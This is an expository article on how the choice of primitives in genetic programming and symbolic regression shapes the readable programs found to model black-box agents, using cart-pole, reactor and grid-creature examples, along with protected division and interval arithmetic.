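# Fixed Operator Sets in the Search for Readable Programs That Model Black-Box Agents

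## Programs as models of an agent whose workings are hidden

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a trained neural network that steers a robot, a person, a laboratory animal or a language model. Its policy is the rule by which it turns observations, or a history of them, into actions. Often an observer can record an agent's observations and actions but can't read its policy, and the agent is then called a black box. Its workings may be inaccessible, or they may be open to inspection but still unreadable, as with the weights of a neural network.

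One way to study a black-box agent is to record many of its observations and the action it took on each, then search for a short program that gives the same actions on the same observations. A computer assembles candidate programs from basic operations that a person chose beforehand, such as addition, comparison and if-then-else, and keeps the ones that best match the record. Each basic operation is a primitive, and the full list of primitives is the operator set. The set is fixed if it does not change during the search.

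Short programs are appealing mostly because they are small enough for a person to follow. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a network policy chains together thousands of non-linear operations. No single weight means much by itself. A person can work through a formula of five symbols by hand, predict its output in an unrecorded situation, and see at once which observations it doesn't use.

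### A cart and a pole

The usual small example is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged on top. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle from upright (θ) and the pole's angular velocity (ω). It pushes the cart many times a second and fails if the pole falls or the cart runs off the track. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017), the agent picks a force between −10 and +10 newtons every 0.025 seconds.

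Suppose the agent is a trained network that balances the pole well, and that a search comes back with this program, which is of a kind that searches on this task do return:

a = 10θ + ω

Here a is the force, positive angles lean to the right, and positive forces push to the right. An agent that follows the formula pushes the cart toward the side the pole is leaning to, harder if the pole is still falling that way and more gently if it is already swinging back. The formula does not include the cart's position or velocity, so an agent that followed it exactly would do nothing to bring the cart back to the middle of the track. A reader can see this from the formula in seconds but could not see it from a table of weights.

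Search programs usually represent a formula such as 10 × θ + ω as an expression tree. The primitive + is at the top, with the primitive × on one branch and the variable ω on the other. The number 10 and the variable θ are below the ×. The computer evaluates the tree from the leaves upward, so that each primitive's inputs have values before it runs. With θ = 0.05 and ω = −0.2, the × gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the + gives 0.5 + (−0.2) = 0.3. The pole leans right but is already moving back, and the result is a weak push to the right.

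The leaves are the terminals, which are either input variables (θ, ω) or constants (10). The operator set in this example needs only + and ×.

Constants look like a detail, but they can decide whether a search finds the formula at all. Hein and colleagues let the computer draw any number between −20 and 20. Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues, in *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas*, a paper from 2012, allowed only 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. With those, 10 has to enter as 2 × 5, and the cart-pole formula grows from five symbols to seven. The longest formula in their experiments had six. (Whether the primitives and terminals can express a solution at all is the property of sufficiency.)

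### The search problem

Take an operator set O, a set of terminals T and a size limit K, say the largest number of nodes a tree may have. Together they define a collection of programs, P(O, T, K). Take also a record of n observations x₁ … xₙ and the actions a₁ … aₙ that the agent chose. The problem is to find the program p in P(O, T, K) that makes the average error

(1/n) Σ |p(xᵢ) − aᵢ|

as small as possible. If the actions are choices such as "left" and "right" rather than numbers, the computer counts agreements instead. This kind of search, for a formula's structure as well as its constants, is symbolic regression. How closely the program's actions match the agent's on a stated set of inputs is its fidelity.

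The limit K is needed because a program with comparison, if-then-else and unlimited room could store the whole record as a chain of cases. Such a program would have perfect fidelity on that record but would explain nothing.

The stated set of inputs matters too, because two programs can agree on some inputs and differ on others. *BASIL* (2025), which evolves compact rule-based policies, gives one for a cart-pole task where the agent can only push left or right: push right if θ > −0.02 and ω > −0.30, otherwise push left. The rule earned the maximum reward of 500 in its test episodes. At θ = 0.05 and ω = −0.2, it agrees with the sign of 10θ + ω, since both push right. At θ = 0.01 and ω = −0.2, the formula gives −0.1, a push to the left, but the rule still pushes right. A record without states like the second one could not distinguish the two programs, so a perfect match on it would not show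 which of them the agent resembles.

Even a one-line rule can be misread. The explanation in *BASIL* describes the velocity condition as requiring a positive angular velocity, but the threshold is −0.30, so a pole swinging slowly back also meets it.

### One generation of genetic programming

For all but the smallest limits, P(O, T, K) holds too many programs to test one by one. The classic answer is genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs and improves it by selection, recombination and random change. Before a run starts, the user has five things to settle, which Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, call the preparatory steps:

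1. the terminals,
2. the primitives,
3. the fitness measure, which scores each program,
4. the parameters of the run, above all the population size,
5. the rule for stopping and for picking the program to report.

The terminals and primitives define the space of programs, and the fitness measure sets the goal of the search. Koza and Poli consider choosing the terminals and primitives usually straightforward. That seems fair for an engineer who knows what a robot's motors can do, but less obviously so when the aim is to explain a black box, because nobody knows in advance which operations would describe its policy well.

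A toy run on the cart-pole agent shows how the loop works. The primitives are +, − and ×, and the record contains three pairs of state and force: (θ = 0.05, ω = −0.2) with 0.3, (θ = −0.02, ω = 0.1) with −0.1, and (θ = 0.1, ω = 0.5) with 1.5.

The computer begins with random trees. It draws a primitive for the top, then a primitive or a terminal for each branch, and allows only terminals once a branch reaches the depth limit. Suppose it produces θ + ω, 10 × θ, θ × ω and 3 − ω. It runs all four on the three observations and compares the outputs with the recorded forces. The average errors are 0.51, 0.27, 0.62 and 2.30. None of the programs is good, but selection only requires that some have lower errors than others.

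Next the computer picks parents. Fitter programs are more likely to be picked, but the choice is partly random. Hein and colleagues used tournaments, in which the computer draws three programs at random and takes the fittest. In crossover, the computer chooses a point in each parent and swaps the subtrees that start there. Suppose the parents are θ + ω and 10 × θ. If the computer chooses the leaf θ in the first parent and the top of the tree in the second, the offspring are (10 × θ) + ω, which fits the record exactly, and the single leaf θ, which does not.

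Mutation works on one parent. Standard mutation replaces a random subtree with a new random one. Hein and colleagues changed only the constants, replacing each with a draw from a normal distribution around the old value, with a standard deviation of a tenth of that value. A program that contains 9.1 × θ can therefore move gradually toward 10 × θ without changing its structure.

The offspring then replace the old population, and the scoring starts again. Crossover succeeded immediately here because the example was designed that way. For cart-pole, Hein and colleagues evolved 1,000 programs for 1,000 generations. Crossover produced 45 percent of each new generation, copying 5 percent, automatic simplification 10 percent, and adjusting constants 10 percent. The other 30 percent, an unusually high share, were new random trees. They had found that smaller populations with fewer random trees often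 settled too early on mediocre solutions.

A run need not end with a single winner. These are the six programs from the toy run, with size counted in nodes:

| Program | Size | Average error | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 0.58 | yes |
| 10 × θ | 3 | 0.27 | yes |
| θ + ω | 3 | 0.51 | no |
| θ × ω | 3 | 0.62 | no |
| 3 − ω | 3 | 2.30 | no |
| (10 × θ) + ω | 5 | 0 | yes |

The Pareto front consists of the programs for which no other program found is better on one goal without being worse on another. The leaf θ is a poor model of the agent, but it stays on the front because no other program that small has a lower error. The program θ + ω is not on the front because 10 × θ is the same size and has a lower error. A reader can compare the programs on the front and decide how much added accuracy justifies one more symbol.

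On the real task, the front has a clear bend. Hein and colleagues scored programs by the penalty they incurred while balancing a simulated pole, rather than by agreement with an agent, and weighted some primitives more heavily than others when measuring size. Programs of size below 5 did much worse than a trained network. From size 13 upward, the median penalty was 27.5 or less, compared with 27.1 for the network. The network was small, with two hidden layers of ten units each, but writing it as the same kind of tree would have given a size of 2,471.

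### Origins, and how common the approach is

Genetic programming has been applied to pole balancing almost since the method began. Koza and Keane (1990) bred programs for this sort of control task in *Cart centering and broom balancing by genetically breeding populations*. Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, which established the field, argued that seemingly different problems from many fields can be recast as searches for a program, and that simulated breeding can carry out those searches. In this scheme, the user chooses the primitives before the run begins.

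Twenty years later Maes and colleagues put readability first. They noted that interpretability had no accepted formal definition and proposed a working one, under which a policy is interpretable, relative to a chosen language, if a few symbols of that language are enough to describe it. (*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), still treats the lack of a definition as a problem.) Maes and colleagues used a language with six primitives that take two inputs (+, −, ×, ÷, min, max) and five that take one (square root, logarithm, absolute value, negation, reciprocal). A formula in this language gives every available action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest score.

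Their search was not genetic. On a task called Linear Point, where the agent pushes a point with position y and velocity v, they first wrote out all 106,856 formulas of at most five symbols. They compared the formulas' choices on 100 sampled states and kept the shortest from each group that chose alike, which left 907. Then they treated these as slot machines with unknown payouts. Each play was one simulated run, and the next play always went to the formula with the highest value of

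average return so far + 2 / (number of runs so far),

so that little-tried formulas still got a chance. The budget was a million runs, and ten million when they allowed six symbols.

The best six-symbol formula on Linear Point was (−y − v)a, where y is position, v is velocity and the action a is either −1 or 1. The score is highest when a has the opposite sign to y + v, so the policy pushes against the sum of position and velocity. On a simulated HIV treatment task, the best formula was √E′ / ln(T₁′), where E′ and T₁′ are the concentrations at the next time step of the immune cells that respond to the virus and the healthy cells it attacks. Readable policies are meant to let a doctor assess and dispute a formula like this one.

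How much performance the readable formulas gave up varied by task. On the HIV task, the formula scored 3.74 billion, compared with a best published score of 4.16 billion for fitted Q iteration, a standard learning method whose policies are hard to read. On a task of swinging up a two-link arm, the best formula scored about a third as much as fitted Q iteration. On bicycle balancing, the formulas were optimal.

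Maes and colleagues also write that six-symbol formulas beat a planner looking ten steps ahead on every benchmark, whether or not the formula could use a simulated next step. In their own results, however, the planner did better on HIV when the formula could not use the simulated step, scoring 3.0 billion to the formula's 5.2 million. The best formula in that case contained only one of the two drug doses, so the policy picked the other at random.

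These formulas were policies in their own right, with no agent behind them to copy. Fitting a simpler model to the recorded outputs of a more complex one is distillation, and the result is often called a surrogate model. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separates the two cases. The survey covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counts 88 that produce an interpretable policy, more than for any other way of explaining a policy as a whole. Of these, 54 learn the readable policy directly and 34 fit a surrogate to an opaque one, though the surrogates in the survey's own table add up to 35:

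| Form of the policy | Learned directly | Surrogate for an opaque policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of sub-policies | 20 | – |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |

The total of 88 includes eight hierarchical works and four works on directly learned decision trees that, by Saulières's own account, did not aim at interpretability. Equations, the form closest to a = 10θ + ω, are the rarest, and only two of the listed works use one as a surrogate for an existing agent. Both used genetic algorithms to find their equations.

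## What each kind of primitive lets a program express

Whether a search returns an equation, a set of rules or a mixture depends on the primitives a person gave it. With only + and ×, it can return only equations. If it also has > and if-then-else, it can return rules too.

Some policies need no primitives. In the mountain car task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. Hein and colleagues found that a program with a single node, the car's velocity, gets the car to the top by pushing it in the direction it is already moving. Longer programs improved on this only by getting there in fewer steps.

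### Arithmetic

The set {+, −, ×} gives polynomials, which are sums of terms, each a constant times some variables. In *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, Makke and Chawla (2023) illustrate how a list of primitives determines a class of functions: addition, subtraction, multiplication and the constants 1 and −1 yield exactly the polynomials with integer coefficients. If the search can also use any decimal constant, the coefficients can be decimals. The cart-pole formula 10θ + ω is a linear polynomial.

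Polynomials have no jumps or corners, and any polynomial that isn't a constant grows without limit in some direction. A polynomial can therefore match an agent closely on the recorded states but give very large forces just outside them.

Division adds the rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials. These can level off as an input grows, or shoot up as 1/x does near 0. De Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Dynamic Symbolic Policies with Genetic Programming*, evolved one for a simulated chemical reactor:

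u = T_c⁴ / T*³ − T_r

Here u is the coolant flow, T_c is the cooling jacket temperature, T_r is the reactor temperature, and T* is the reactor's target temperature. If all three temperatures are equal, the flow is zero. The fourth power makes the policy very sensitive to the jacket temperature, since a 1 percent rise in T_c raises the first term by about 4 percent.

No ratio of polynomials equals eˣ, ln x or sin x, though a ratio can approximate each of them over a limited range. De Vries and colleagues chose primitives to suit each task. They used arithmetic and powers for a mass on a spring, added sine and cosine for a two-link arm whose observations include angles, and added the exponential and logarithm for the reactor, where temperatures run from about 200 to 600.

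### Conditions and choices

A comparison takes two numbers and returns true or false. If-then-else takes a truth value and two alternatives, and returns one of the alternatives. Together with arithmetic, these operators let a program divide the possible observations into regions and use a different formula in each. The boundary is a straight line for the condition θ > 0 and a circle for θ² + ω² > 1.

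And, or and not combine conditions. The cart-pole rule from *BASIL* takes ten nodes with "and". Without it, a program can nest one conditional in another:

if(θ > −0.02, if(ω > −0.30, 1, −1), −1)

This has 11 nodes, because the fallback action −1 now appears twice. The repetition adds only one node here, but it would add 20 if the fallback were a 20-node formula.

No combination of "and" and "or" can produce "not", because switching an input of either one from false to true never switches the output from true to false. The operator set of Hein and colleagues has "and" and "or" but no "not". This barely limits what programs can express, since they can reverse a comparison instead. For example, "not θ > 0" is the same as θ < 0 except when θ is 0.

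For agents with a short menu of actions, argmax is often the natural primitive. It returns the position of its largest argument. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, fitted formulas to simulated creatures that live on a grid, eat grass and choose their moves with small evolved neural networks. A creature can go left, up, right or down, or stay, and the formula's output is the number of the action, from 1 to 5. With g for the amount of grass in each direction and underfoot, the policy "always go where there is most grass" takes six symbols:

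argmax(g_left, g_up, g_right, g_down, g_here)

One long-lived creature turned out to follow something slightly different:

argmax(g_left, g_up, g_right, age)

It moves toward whichever of left, up and right has the most grass, and moves down once its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds all three amounts. The formula disagreed with the network on only 3 of 512 random inputs. A reader can see at once that the formula does not use the amount of grass below. A program built from comparisons, "and" and if-then-else can express the same policy by testing whether the first value is at least as large as the other three, then comparing the second with the remaining two, and so on. This takes 28 nodes instead of five.

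### Saturating and folding

The primitive tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and barely changes numbers near 0. It suits an agent whose motor has a maximum force. Min and max can also limit a value, but they cut it off abruptly. For example, max(−10, min(10, u)) limits u to 10 newtons in either direction. The absolute value, abs, removes a number's sign, so a lean to the left counts the same as an equal lean to the right.

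Abs and max can each replace the other, given arithmetic:

|x| = max(x, −x)

max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|) / 2

These primitives cannot make a function jump, nor can they produce every continuous function that polynomials and if-then-else can. The Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture, with roots in work from 1956, held that +, × and max are enough to build any continuous function made of finitely many polynomial pieces. *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (Lai, Lim and Ren, 2026) constructs a continuous function with quadratic pieces that no finite combination of polynomials with +, × and max can equal, and computer-checked counterexamples exist with as few as five variables. *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is true for splines* (2025) proves that the conjecture does hold for pieces with flat boundaries, so max is enough for a continuous policy with straight boundaries, such as a force that levels off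 at a limit.

### Memory

All the programs above are static, meaning they compute an action from the current observation alone. A static program therefore always gives the same action for the same observation. Suppose an agent responds to one particular observation by pushing left half the time and right half the time, depending on what happened earlier. No static program can match more than half of those pushes, whatever primitives it has.

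The simplest remedy is to add past observations to the terminals. A program that has both the current angle θ and the previous angle θ′ can estimate the pole's angular velocity as (θ − θ′)/0.025. But the list of terminals grows quickly. Hein and colleagues used the last 30 observations of each of six variables, or 180 numbers, to make up for the hidden variables in a simulated industrial plant.

De Vries and colleagues instead gave programs their own memory. A *dynamic symbolic policy* has a few latent variables, a₁, a₂ and so on, that persist from one moment to the next. For each latent variable, an expression tree computes its rate of change from the observations y, the latent variables, the previous action u and the target x\*. Another tree, the readout, computes the action from the latent variables and the target. Genetic programming evolves all the trees together. Crossover swaps parts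 only between trees in the same position, so a readout never exchanges parts with a latent variable's tree. The search discards any readout that contains no latent variables.

The clearest case is the mass on a spring. The policy has to bring the mass to a target position, and in one version of the task it can observe the position but not the velocity. The best static policy was u = 0.75x\* − 0.11, which does not use the observed position at all. The best dynamic policy was:

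u = 0.45(a₁ + x\*)

da₁/dt = 2a₂ − u + x\*

da₂/dt = −a₂ − 0.99u + y₁

where y₁ is the observed position.

The spring in this version has no friction, which explains why every static policy failed. A force that depends only on position acts like another spring, so the mass keeps swinging. Stopping it takes a force that opposes its motion. In the dynamic policy, a₂ follows the position with a delay, a₁ follows a₂ with a further delay, and the force follows a₁. A delayed position is roughly the current position minus the velocity times the delay, so the force includes a part that opposes the velocity, even though the program never observes velocity.

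Without noise, the mass settles about 2 percent beyond the target. At rest both rates of change are zero, and for this spring the force equals the position, so solving the equations for y₁ gives x\*/0.98.

De Vries and colleagues ran seven experiments, with 20 evolutionary runs each. The best dynamic policy beat the best static one in all seven, and beat a neural network with a similar kind of memory in three. On the two tasks with hidden velocities (the spring and the two-link arm), no static policy succeeded, while the dynamic ones did about as well as the network. The gains were less reliable when the properties of the spring or the reactor varied between trials. Some of those runs ended with a dynamic policy worse than any static one, which the researchers attribute to the much larger space of programs. They scored programs on the task rather than on agreement with another agent, so the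 experiments do not test how well memory helps a program copy a black box.

### Sufficiency and convenience

Some combinations of primitives and terminals are insufficient, meaning that no program built from them solves the problem. Antonov, Bäck and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Functional Analysis Approach to Symbolic Regression* that for some choices of primitives no finite combination equals the target function, so a search may never reach zero error however long it runs. In the example of the spring with the hidden velocity, the terminals were insufficient, and no additional primitive could have made the static policies work.

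A set that needs 300 nodes to express a policy is as sufficient as one that needs six. Program length is a matter of convenience, which may matter as much as sufficiency to someone who wants to read the result.

Programs built only from {+, −, ×} compute polynomials, and no polynomial can closely match an agent that pushes with force +1 if θ > 0 and −1 otherwise. Suppose some polynomial p had an error below 1 at every angle. Then p(θ) would be above 0 for every positive θ, and p(0) would be below 0 because the agent pushes with −1 there. But p is continuous, so if it is below 0 at θ = 0, it is also below 0 at small positive angles, which is a contradiction. Every polynomial is therefore wrong by at least 1 at some angle near the switch. Judged by its largest error, the best polynomial is no better than the program 0, which never pushes and is always wrong by exactly 1.

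On average polynomials do better. The table compares several programs with this agent, for angles spread evenly between −1 and 1:

| Program | Nodes | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 × θ | 3 | 0.41 | 1 |
| θ × (2.42 − 1.69 × θ × θ) | 9 | 0.27 | 1 |
| tanh(100 × θ) | 4 | 0.007 | 1 |
| max(−1, min(1, 100 × θ)) | 7 | 0.005 | 1 |
| θ / abs(θ) | 4 | 0 | 0, but undefined at θ = 0 |
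| if(θ > 0, 1, −1) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows are the best straight line and the best cubic by average error. The tanh and max programs are almost perfect, but they cross from −1 to 1 through every value in between, so they fail very close to the switch. The argument about polynomials used only continuity, so it applies to any program built from continuous primitives, because combining them always gives a continuous program. Whether the failure matters depends on how often the agent is in that narrow band, and an agent that balances a pole well spends most of its time there.

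Division escapes the argument because it can jump where its denominator is 0. The program θ/|θ| is 1 for positive angles and −1 for negative ones, and it is even shorter than the conditional. (At θ = 0 it is 0/0, and its value depends on how the search handles undefined results.) The same trick can replace any conditional of this form. For c ≠ 0,

if(c > 0, a, b) = b + (a − b)(1 + c/|c|)/2

If c is positive, c/|c| is 1, so the last factor is 1 and the result is b + (a − b) = a. If c is negative, the last factor is 0 and the result is b. So {+, −, ×, ÷, abs} can express piecewise rules, except on the boundaries, without a comparison or conditional.

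Replacing the conditional with the formula makes a program harder to read. With single terminals for a, b and c, the formula has 14 nodes and the conditional has six. The formula also contains b and c twice, so any longer expression in either place is duplicated. A chain of three conditions, each in the "otherwise" part of the one before, takes 16 nodes with if-then-else and 92 with the formula. Swapping the roles of a and b, so that the long branch appears only once, reduces the 92 nodes to 40. But a reader still has to work out that c/|c| tests the sign of c.

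The step that turns a program's output into an action can also supply a missing primitive. If the cart goes right whenever the output is positive and left otherwise, the one-node program θ copies this agent exactly. Maes and colleagues used formulas to score each action and a fixed rule to choose among them, so they were in effect using an argmax that they didn't count among their primitives.

### One operator for everything

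In Boolean logic, a single primitive is sufficient for every function. NAND is false if both its inputs are true, and true otherwise. From it come

not c = NAND(c, c)

c and d = NAND(NAND(c, d), NAND(c, d))

and "or" follows from these. The logician Charles Peirce knew this around 1880 but did not publish it, and the result now usually carries the name of Henry Sheffer, who published on it in 1913. The price is again repetition. The two-part condition in the *BASIL* rule has seven nodes with "and" and 15 with NAND, since each comparison appears twice.

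Nobody had a comparable primitive for ordinary formulas until 2026. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, found one by exhaustive computer search:

eml(x, y) = eˣ − ln y

With the constant 1, this operator generates everything on a scientific calculator: arithmetic, powers, roots, logarithms, the trigonometric functions and constants such as π. The exponential is easy, because ln 1 = 0 and so eml(x, 1) = eˣ. The logarithm takes three steps:

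1. eml(1, x) = e − ln x
2. eml(e − ln x, 1) = eᵉ/x
3. eml(1, eᵉ/x) = e − (e − ln x) = ln x

Subtraction then follows, because eml(ln x, eʸ) = x − y. Written out in full, x − y becomes

eml(eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)), eml(y, 1))

which is 11 symbols in place of three. According to Odrzywołek's searches, no shorter version exists. A product takes at least 17 symbols and a sum 19. Substituting a product into a sum gives at least 35 symbols for the cart-pole formula 10θ + ω, before the program has built the number 10 out of 1s. Even the number 2 takes 19 symbols.

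The agent that pushes +1 or −1 is even harder to express readably in eml. The program θ/|θ| has an eml version because |θ| = √(θ²). Odrzywołek's compiler, which translates ordinary formulas into eml, uses 105 symbols for x/y, 139 for √x and 75 for x². Together they give at least 317 symbols for a policy that takes six with if-then-else. The compiler doesn't look for the shortest form, and exhaustive search reduces x/y to 17 symbols, but even a shortened version of the whole program would be unreadable.

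A uniform set of this kind is attractive for a search because every node is the same, so a computer can fix the shape of the tree and adjust numbers in it by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Odrzywołek tried this on targets built from eml. From random starting points, training recovered the right formula in every run for trees two levels deep, in about a quarter of runs at three or four levels, and in under 1 percent at five. It failed in all 448 attempts at six levels, and even multiplication needs a tree eight levels deep.

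Odrzywołek (2026), in *Diversity of EML-type operators*, explains that "elementary" means the operations of a scientific calculator, and that some broader definitions in pure mathematics include functions eml can't express. Many of the constructions also use complex numbers to reach a real result, or rely on the convention that ln 0 is minus infinity.

The same work describes a single operator for rational functions, x # y = 1/(x − y), which needs the constants 0 and 1. With it, x − y is (x # y) # 0. The work also shows why the number of primitives is a poor measure of simplicity. One can define an operator \* whose first input selects the operation to carry out, so that ((−1) \* x) \* y is x + y, ((−2) \* x) \* y is x − y, and −3 and −4 select multiplication and division. This replaces four operators with one, but that one still contains all four operations.

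### Primitives that a set could do without

People usually include some redundant primitives, which the rest of the set can already express. Hein and colleagues include both > and <, although a < b can be written as b > a. Maes and colleagues include the reciprocal as well as division, so the reciprocal of x takes two symbols instead of the three in 1 ÷ x.

*Generating Redundant Features with Unsupervised Multi-Tree Genetic Programming* (2018) includes a² and a³ as useful building blocks even though × can produce them. It omits cosine as too similar to sine. It also omits subtraction and division, partly because a search easily produces X − X and X ÷ X, which are only the constants 0 and 1.

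A redundant primitive can change what a search can find when program size is limited. If-then-else, for example, adds almost nothing to what programs of unlimited size can express, but it adds a great deal to what short programs can express. With a limit of ten nodes, a set that includes it can express "a if c > 0, otherwise b", while a set without it cannot, because the replacement formula has 14 nodes.

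Each extra primitive also enlarges the search by adding an option at every branching point, and many of the new programs are equivalent to old ones. This redundancy is partly why Maes and colleagues could discard nearly all of their short formulas as duplicates.

Near-duplicate primitives can also keep a search from finding the exact formula. Makke and Chawla fitted weighted sums of ready-made functions to 20 points from simple polynomials. The method recovered the polynomials exactly when it could use only powers of x, but it returned only approximations once they added sine, cosine, tangent, the exponential and the S-shaped sigmoid function. Between −1 and 1, sin x is very close to x − x³/6, so swapping one for the other barely changes the fit.

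Redundancy may also help genetic programming. It can give the search more ways to reach the same function, and some mutations then change a program's form without changing its output, which may let later mutations reach a better program. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) notes that the many studies of redundancy in genetic programming disagree on whether it helps the search.

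## Undefined results and mixed types

The program θ/|θ| copies an agent that pushes +1 or −1 depending on which way the pole leans, except at θ = 0, where it is 0/0, which is undefined. Someone writing the formula by hand would notice this and define a value for θ = 0, but genetic programming combines parts at random and constantly produces undefined expressions. Crossover can create a program that divides by θ − θ or takes the logarithm of a negative velocity. If the operator set includes comparisons, crossover can also create a program that adds the truth value of θ > 0 to a speed.

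An operator set has closure if every primitive accepts any value that another primitive or a terminal can produce. The set {+, −, ×} has closure over the numbers. Adding ÷, log or > breaks closure, so the designer has to decide how to handle undefined results and mixed types.

Undefined results can appear early in a search. The chapter after *Getting Ready to Run Genetic Programming*, in the same textbook, works through a run that has only four programs and the target x² + x + 1. The first mutation turns the program 2 + 0 into (x ÷ x) + 0, which lowers its total error over 21 test points from 17.98 to 11.0. But one of the test points is x = 0, where the new program would have no value under ordinary division.

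### Putting a number in the gap

The usual solution is a protected operator, which returns an agreed number when the ordinary operator is undefined. The most common protected division returns a/b if b is not 0, and 1 if it is. *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* (Dick, 2017) traces this version to Koza's early work. The textbook run also uses protected division, so x ÷ x is 1 even when x is 0. The baseline system in *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* (Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos, 2010) includes a similar protected logarithm, which returns log|x| if x is not 0, and 0 if it is.

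Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, kept the denominator away from zero instead:

a ÷ b = sign(b) × a / (|b| + ε)

log x = log(|x| + ε)

with ε = 10⁻⁶.

Ni, Drieberg and Rockett went further in *The use of an analytic quotient operator in genetic programming* (2013) and replaced division with a smooth function. The software package HeuristicLab includes it as an alternative to protected division:

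AQ(a, b) = a / √(1 + b²)

The table shows what each rule returns for 1 ÷ b. It takes sign(0) to be 0, as most software does.

| b | Ordinary division | Koza's rule | ε-rule | Analytic quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0995 |
| 0.001 | 1000 | 1000 | 999 | 1.00 |
| 0 | undefined | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.001 | −1000 | −1000 | −999 | 1.00 |
| −10 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0995 |

Koza's rule changes the result only where the denominator is exactly zero, so the spikes on either side remain. A program that contains 1/(θ − 0.03) may fit every recorded state, then output an enormous force when the pole leans by 0.0301. The ε-rule limits the spike, but the limit is a million times the numerator.

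Koza's rule also lets programs express a conditional that is not in the operator set. The program 0 ÷ x returns 1 when x is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise. Adding c × (0 ÷ (x − k)) to a program therefore changes its output by c at x = k and nowhere else. These eight extra nodes can correct a program's error on one recorded observation without capturing anything new about the agent. Dick observes that genetic programming often exploits the quirks of protected operators in this general way, which improves accuracy on the training data but reduces it on new data.

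The analytic quotient has no spikes, because its result is never larger in size than a. Ni, Drieberg and Rockett found that it gave lower errors than both protected and unprotected division on a range of regression tasks, and they attribute this mainly to its lack of discontinuities. The quotient is also differentiable. As *Automatic and Exact Differentiation of Genetic Programming Trees* explains, a tree made entirely of infinitely differentiable primitives is itself infinitely differentiable, so a computer can calculate exactly how its output responds to small changes.

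But the analytic quotient approximates division poorly when b is small, and it ignores the sign of b. It also can't produce a jump, so no program built from +, −, × and the analytic quotient can match the ±1 agent close to its switch.

Readers have to know which rule applies to undefined results. When Virgolin and colleagues surveyed how well people understand formulas, they asked in some questions whether a formula is always defined. Under the ε-rules they used in their search, every formula is always defined.

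### Rejecting unsafe formulas

A search can keep ordinary division and throw out the programs that might misuse it. Keijzer (2003), in *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*, did this by working out the range of values that each part of a program can take. The computer starts from the known range of every input and applies rules such as these:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

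[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] ÷ [c, d] is undefined if the range from c to d includes 0

log [a, b] is undefined if a ≤ 0

Suppose θ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Then θ + 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so 1/(θ + 0.5) never divides by zero. The denominator of 1/(θ + 0.1) lies between −0.1 and 0.3, which includes zero, so the computer gives that program the worst possible score, even if no recorded angle is near −0.1.

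One of Keijzer's test problems was to recover x₁ to the power x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Without interval arithmetic, 98 percent of runs failed to find a meaningful solution. Dick repeated the test with 100 runs, each trained on 20 random points and tested on 10,000. Unprotected operators failed in 82 runs, and protected ones also did poorly. Interval arithmetic gave much better results on new points, though the search fitted its training data more slowly.

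Several of the runs without interval arithmetic had in fact found the right formula, or very nearly:

e^(x₂ × log x₁)

This equals x₁ to the power x₂ everywhere except at x₁ = 0, where the logarithm is undefined. With the protected logarithm of Pennachin and colleagues, it gives 1 there, although 0 to any positive power is 0. A search that uses interval arithmetic to prevent wild errors can never return this formula, because x₁ may be 0, even though the formula is an almost perfect explanation.

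It also rules out some safe formulas. The rules treat each appearance of a variable as if it could vary separately, so for x between 0 and 1 they put x − x between −1 and 1. Pennachin and colleagues give the example of 1/(1 + x × x) for x between −2 and 2. The denominator is between 1 and 5, but the rules put x × x between −4 and 4 and the denominator between −3 and 5. That range includes 0, so the program is rejected.

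Pennachin and colleagues proposed affine arithmetic, which tracks which quantities share a source, so it computes x − x as exactly 0. It also accepts 1/(2 + x − 0.5x), which interval arithmetic would reject on the same range. On 15 test problems, their system needed fewer evaluations than the baseline and had no extreme errors on unseen data. The system also rescaled each program's output to fit the data, and they found that neither the range checks nor the rescaling was reliable alone.

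Affine arithmetic does not fix their own example, at least with the simple multiplication rule they describe, which still gives x × x a range from −4 to 4. A separate squaring primitive, which their operator set includes, would fix it if its rule gives a range from 0 to 4. So x² can add nothing to what the operator set can express and still determine whether a formula passes the check.

Rejecting invalid programs also wastes effort. In Dick's runs, their share barely fell over the generations because crossover and mutation kept making new ones from valid parents. Dick therefore repaired the offspring. After each change, the computer checks the primitive above the altered part. If its range is undefined, the computer tries other primitives there until one is safe, then continues up to the top of the tree. This restored much of the lost speed.

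The check is reliable only if the input ranges cover the values the program will meet. Dick first estimated the ranges from the training data, and on three of eight problems interval arithmetic failed to control errors on new data. When Dick reran the worst four problems with ranges from earlier work or from the complete data set, the destructive errors disappeared. If a black-box agent balances a pole so well that the recorded θ stays between −0.05 and 0.05, then 1/(θ + 0.1) passes the check but fails when a knock moves θ to −0.1, where the denominator is zero. The physical range of the angle is therefore a better choice than the recorded one.

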